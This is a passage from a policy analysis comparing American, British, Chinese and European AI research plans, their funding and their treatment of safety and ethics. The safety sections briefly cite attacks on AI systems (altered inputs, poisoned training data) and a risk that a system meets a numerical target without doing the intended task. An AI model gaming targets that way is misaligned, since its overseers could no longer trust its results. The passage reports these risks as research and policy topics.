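The British figures are smaller and just as hard to compare. The 2018 Sector Deal offered up to £950 million of support, a total that combined government, industry and university contributions and included up to £342 million from existing budgets. The 2021 strategy instead cited past government investment in AI, which it put at more than £2.3 billion since 2014. The difference between the two totals therefore does not show whether funding grew.

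UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, gave a clearer figure in early 2026, when it committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026–2030, or about £400 million a year. AI is its largest single area of investment. This is public money with a named source and period, although it remains a commitment until UKRI spends it. UKRI also lists £423 million of earlier announcements that it will deliver under the same strategy, including cloud computing for researchers and an upgrade to a Cambridge supercomputer. It does not make clear whether these fall within the £1.6 billion, so adding them could count the same money twice. The £1.6 billion does not include AI work funded from UKRI's general budget.

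### American totals to 2026

The United States has the best public accounts of the four, largely because Executive Order 13859 required agencies to count AI research consistently. The latest figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May. Unlike the 2020 figures above, they include defence agencies.

| Fiscal year | Kind of figure | AI category | AI in other categories | Total |
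|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Budget authority | $2.24 billion | $1.67 billion | $3.91 billion |
| 2025 | Estimate from enacted appropriations | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2026 | President's request | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion | $2.82 billion |

Excluding the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, the 2024 total is about $3.1 billion, more than three times the 2020 request. Some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting. A quarter of the 2024 total is National Institutes of Health work that the agency considers partly relevant to AI but files under other headings, such as data analysis.

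The 2026 request is a third below the 2025 estimate, but it would be wrong to report this as a fall in American AI research, because the request shows what the administration wanted. NITRD cautions that requests tend to be lower than what agencies eventually spend, and that these figures may not match final spending. Congress also took a different view from the administration. In *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the engineering society ASME sees sustained bipartisan support for research funding in Congress's 2026 decisions.

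Two months after NITRD's figures came a much larger number. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presented "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to AI for science, without saying over how many years. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, itemises some of it:

- The Department of Energy offered over $250 million in research awards.
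- The military was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from 2027.
- NASA's head expected to contribute over $100 million over the next few years.

GovCon Wire, a trade news site, also reports up to about $560 million from the National Science Foundation, mostly for automated laboratories. These items come to roughly $2.4 billion, less than half of the headline figure. More than half of the $2.4 billion depends on the 2027 budget, which Congress had not passed.

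The $5 billion may not be new money either. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that Kratsios testified it will come out of existing agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027. The Department of Energy (2026) separately announced more than $800 million in support from outside partners, some of which may be in kind. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of AI usage and cloud credits. Adding the pledge to NITRD's totals would double-count an unknown amount, because those totals already include some uses of AI in other sciences.

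### Chinese state spending since 2018

Newer figures for China are larger, but they do not update the 2018 estimate because they measure a different kind of spending. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital expenditure, which pays for things like data centres and chips, would reach $84–98 billion in 2025, including $56 billion from government. Comparing that $56 billion with NITRD's $4 billion would repeat the mistake commentators made with Jamieson's $70 billion.

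The official budget is no more help in estimating AI spending. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) gives 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, about 50% more than the 2018 figure if the two cover the same items. Calculating the amount for AI would require AI's current share, and the shares from 2018 predate the boom in generative AI. China's government very probably spends more on AI research than it did then, but how much more is unknown.

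### How far private investment changes the picture

Private investment is so much larger than public funding that it determines any comparison of total resources. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. NITRD's total estimate for that year is about 1.5 per cent of the US private figure.

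The ratio of 23 exaggerates the gap, however, because it largely excludes what big Chinese technology firms spend of their own money. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, which means the American build-out is five to seven times as large.

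Rhodium's figures also cast some doubt on the Bank of America forecast that the state would supply most of the money. They imply that the 13 firms spent about 460 billion yuan in 2025, more than the roughly 400 billion yuan the bank expected from government. Rhodium and the bank may have separated state from company spending differently, since some large Chinese investors are state-owned.

The United States therefore clearly leads in private investment, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. This lead is a much poorer guide to the kind of research the R&D plans cover. Most of the money pays for computing capacity and commercial products, so a country could have the most data centres in the world and still underfund the research that companies neglect.

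## How the plans treat safety and ethics

A government's plan can address the risks of AI by funding research into them, setting out principles for developers, or promising binding rules. The US R&D plans mostly propose research. China's 2017 plan promises all three, and the EU's strategy began with principles and led to a law. Many comparisons count every mention of ethics equally, whether it introduces a research topic or a future law.

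The National Science and Technology Council's 2023 US plan explicitly leaves regulation to other federal documents, and gives the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework as examples. The Blueprint is a statement of principles and the Framework is voluntary guidance, so neither binds companies.

### Ethics and safety in the three US editions

NITRD's 2016 plan treats ethics (Strategy 3) largely as an engineering problem. It calls on researchers to make AI systems transparent enough for people to check them for bias, and to try to build ethical reasoning into them. One design pairs the working AI with a second program that judges each action on legal or ethical grounds. Another uses logical constraints to keep the system's behaviour within an ethical doctrine. The plan acknowledges that ethical principles are often vague, differ between cultures and are hard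 to turn into algorithms.

The 2019 edition kept all this and added an update on recent work, such as a joint programme on fairness by the National Science Foundation and Amazon. It also called for engineers to work with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers.

The 2023 plan rewrites the strategy, dropping the designs for ethical machines and concentrating on organisations and the people AI affects. It proposes research on how AI changes workplaces, how communities can take part in decisions about it, and how to spread its benefits more widely, for example beyond wealthy hospitals. It also suggests exploring review boards, like those in medicine, that could steer researchers away from projects with likely harms and no clear benefits. The plan does not set up such a board.

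Strategy 4, on safety and security, changed in a different direction. The 2016 task force described four sources of danger:

- Engineers cannot test a system in every situation it may meet.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may develop unexpected behaviour.
- Programmers may give a system goals that differ from what they intended.
- People may respond to a system in ways that make it less safe.

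The 2019 additions are mainly about attacks on AI systems. By then researchers had shown that an attacker could fool a system with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. The update says that technical solutions "remain elusive" and lists three new programmes on the problem at the government's defence and intelligence research agencies.

The 2023 edition focuses mainly on how much testing a system needs before deployment when its behaviour is partly unpredictable or unexplained. It also gives more attention to large systems made of many interacting parts, since components that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

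### What became of the long-term safety passage

The 2016 chapter on safety ends with a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means that a system's aims match those of the people it serves. The paragraph considers AI that could repeatedly rewrite and improve its own software, and calls for four kinds of research:

- designs that let a system check whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
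- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- values that provably survive a system's changes to itself

The 2019 edition reprinted the paragraph word for word. The 2023 edition replaced it with one that names "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It adds two other long-term risks: society may come to depend on AI so deeply that failures become impossible to predict, and a system may learn to meet a numerical target without doing the intended task. It says these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research".

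The new text describes the danger more frankly but is much vaguer about how to address it. It no longer lists any of the four research topics as agenda items. Alignment still appears in two places, but with less substance. The security section includes a call for better ways to measure "goal alignment", and Strategy 3 includes one for "values-aligned" design, meaning systems that respect privacy, fairness and accountability. A system could meet that standard and still pursue a goal its designers never intended.

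In a separate White House report of October 2016, however, an NSTC committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, because work on today's security, privacy and safety problems is the best preparation for later ones. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies long-term AI risk, reproduces the passage.

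That argument holds only if present-day work carries over to future systems. Better defences against attack probably would, but few people working on today's privacy problems would have reason to study how to preserve an AI system's values when it modifies itself. Such research therefore needs to be a separate item on the research agenda, as it was in the 2016 R&D plan until the 2023 edition removed it.

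The overlap between editions has also misled readers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told OSTP that value alignment was an important open research area and quoted the R&D plan in support. GCRI (2022) attributed the quotation to the 2016 plan, but it comes from the update added to Strategy 2 in 2019. The 2023 plan drops that sentence too.

### CSET's advice and the 2023 edition

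OSTP's request for comments in February 2022 drew more than 60 responses, most of which discussed Strategy 3 or 4. CSET's *RFI Response* (2022) made 15 recommendations. In the most far-reaching one, CSET urged caution about research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI, both of which the plan then listed as goals. It wanted the government to treat alignment as a strong prerequisite for any project with a realistic chance of building highly general, human-like AI. It argued that the plan should not commit the country to technology that might not serve humanity's interests.

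| CSET's advice | Response in the 2023 edition |
|---|---|
| Make alignment a prerequisite for human-like AI | No. General-purpose AI remains a goal, although the section on human-like AI is gone |
| Recognise that large language models already have general uses | Yes. The text discusses GPT-4 and similar models, including their fabrications and biases |
| Help users judge how far to trust a system | Yes. It calls for research on "appropriately calibrated trust" |
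| Fund privacy-preserving computer vision as an alternative to mass facial surveillance | Partly. Strategy 3 mentions the same privacy techniques, but not this use |
| Study attacks under realistic conditions | Partly. It supports research on simulated attacks, without CSET's stress on realism |
| Study weaknesses in shared AI software, data and models | Partly. It warns about reliance on a few development tools |

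The plan adopts much of CSET's practical advice but omits the condition that might have restrained research. This overlap does not prove that CSET influenced the plan. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the plan came out, so language models would have been hard to ignore anyway, and the 2016 edition already warned against trusting AI too much or too little. The passage on development tools is more likely to reflect CSET's influence, because the safety chapters of the earlier editions had nothing like it.

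The 2023 edition is, if anything, less cautious about general-purpose AI than its predecessors. The 2016 plan reported that most researchers thought general AI was decades away. The new edition drops that estimate and still says that its research priorities "aim toward the vision of general-purpose AI systems". It asks for safeguards and a better theory of what AI can do, but does not require progress on either before research goes further.

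### Rules in China, Europe and Britain

In DigiChina's translation, the 2017 plan from China's State Council calls for initial ethical norms and regulations for AI in some areas by 2020. By 2025, China would have a first set of AI laws and be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. A more comprehensive body of law and ethics would follow by 2030.

Under the chapter on guarantees in China's plan, officials are to study civil and criminal liability, make AI systems traceable, and write safety rules first for fields such as self-driving vehicles and service robots. They are to supervise both the design of algorithms and their use. The plan also calls for a code of conduct for developers, assessment of AI's potential harms, and international work on problems such as "robot alienation", which is perhaps the closest it comes to addressing long-term alignment.

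These provisions are meant to help the industry as well as restrain it. The chapter's first heading is about laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", and the State Council wanted safety rules partly so that companies could apply new technology quickly. The plan also endorses AI that can detect "group cognition and psychological changes" and help maintain social stability. Its ethical provisions therefore offer little protection against state surveillance, the use of AI that worried CSET when it proposed alternatives to facial recognition.

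China has kept to the sequence fairly well. A government expert committee issued principles for AI governance in 2019, and binding rules on generative AI services, which are narrower than a general AI law, took effect in August 2023.

The EU also moved from principles to law. An ethical and legal framework was one of the three pillars of the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. The Act can fairly be counted as an outcome of the EU's strategy, though the Coordinated Plan itself did not bind companies.

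The member states' own plans were weaker on this point. *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 national strategies available in English and found sums for current or future investment in 11 of them. Five countries, including Belgium and Spain, wanted an ethics committee to supervise AI, and Malta proposed a certification programme, but none gave details of the resources for these proposals. The Netherlands did put €2.3 million into a call for projects on explainable and responsible AI.

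In its 2021 AI strategy, the British government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI. The Chinese plan has no similar statement, and the US plan then in force treated the problem as a topic for researchers. The British strategy imposed no rules, however. In the promised white paper on regulation, published in March 2023, the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles but did not give those principles legal force.

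### What the comparative studies measured

In the earliest of the well-known comparisons, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2018) closely read three reports that the White House, the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons issued in October 2016. They asked how each report described a good society with AI and what it expected of government, companies and researchers. They concluded that all three covered ethical, social and economic questions adequately, but that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy. The American text was the broader White House report that MIRI reproduces in part, so their conclusion does not apply directly to the R&D plan.

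*Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compared the EU with the United States on implementation as well as stated aims. It found room for improvement in both, especially the United States. Its approach can distinguish a principle from an enforced rule, which later studies of many more countries cannot easily do.

*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), covers 34 countries. They recorded whether each country's strategy discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust, which they call "algorithmic management", and then assigned the country to the nearest of three clusters. The high cluster has all four topics, the medium one only bias and transparency, and the low one none. The United States was placed in the high cluster and China in the low one. Denford, Dawson and Desouza conclude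 that Western countries are building guardrails while China devotes very little energy to limiting harm.

The Chinese text does not support a score of zero for ethics or transparency. Ethics appears in all three stages of the plan and in the heading of its section on law. The plan also calls for an "open and transparent" system of supervision and lists interpretability among the things to evaluate. A low score is easier to justify for bias and trust. The sections on law and supervision do not mention bias, and the passage on "mutual trust" is about trust between people.

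The clustering method may explain part of the error. If China scores positively on ethics alone, its profile differs from the low cluster on one topic and from each of the others on three, so it joins the low cluster and its one positive score disappears. If it also scores positively on transparency, it differs from every cluster on two topics, so no cluster fits best. The rating therefore depends on how a coder interprets one or two phrases.

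Denford and colleagues also put China in the high cluster for "AI governance", which includes regulation, risks, security and effects on inequality. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that China cares little about harm. They suggest that countries in this cluster may not intend to follow their own governance plans fully, but intentions can't be inferred from topic counts. If China's promises of regulation are discounted as possibly insincere, American passages on ethics should be too.

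Denford and colleagues also compared their results with the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries' AI capacity, and found that countries in the high cluster for algorithmic management tended to score worse on an indicator that combines regulation with public opinion of AI. They suggest that governments write more about these subjects where citizens are uneasy. If so, a long discussion of ethics may be a sign of public concern rather than strong protection.

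In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies for goals, approaches and principles. They copied out the text behind each decision, which makes their coding easier to check. The ethical use of AI is a principle in 68 of the strategies, but human rights are a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it.

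The contrast between 68 and 23 is real, but the two categories differ in breadth. Ethical use includes privacy, transparency, safety and reliability, so almost any strategy will qualify. Human rights is a narrower category, and the figure of 23 covers only strategies that make them a goal. Faveri and Bhasin use a separate code for strategies that treat rights as a principle, so the other 51 governments did not necessarily leave human rights out.

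The coding also cannot establish ethics washing, because that requires evidence of what governments did after publishing their strategies. Such counts can show which subjects have become standard in national strategies, but not whether a government has paid for research, advised developers or made a law.

### Safety and ethics since 2025

The second Trump administration has separated safety from ethics. Its 2025 request for comments on a new R&D plan listed American dominance, human flourishing, and economic and national security among the aims. The 2023 plan had opened with the need to manage AI's risks first in order to seize its opportunities.

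The AI Action Plan nevertheless keeps much of Strategy 4. It recommends a DARPA-led programme on the same interpretability, control and robustness research that it wants in the next R&D plan. This is more specific than anything the 2023 edition offered on long-term risk. But the Action Plan also calls for deleting references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It therefore drops much of Strategy 3 as the Biden administration rewrote it, with its stress on equity.

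Britain and the United States also renamed the institutes they had set up in 2023 to test advanced AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names indicate a shift towards national security and industry, but testing continues. Under the Action Plan, the American centre is to evaluate leading models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points. The 2016 plan used "alignment" in a very different sense.

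The EU has kept the AI Act but delayed its requirements for high-risk systems, the part of the law most closely connected with the 2019 ethics guidelines. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, giving companies at least another year to comply.

In China, a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. The framework has no legal force of its own, so it is closer to the American risk framework than to the AI Act. But it addresses long-term dangers that the 2017 plan barely discussed, which is further evidence that China is not indifferent to AI risk.
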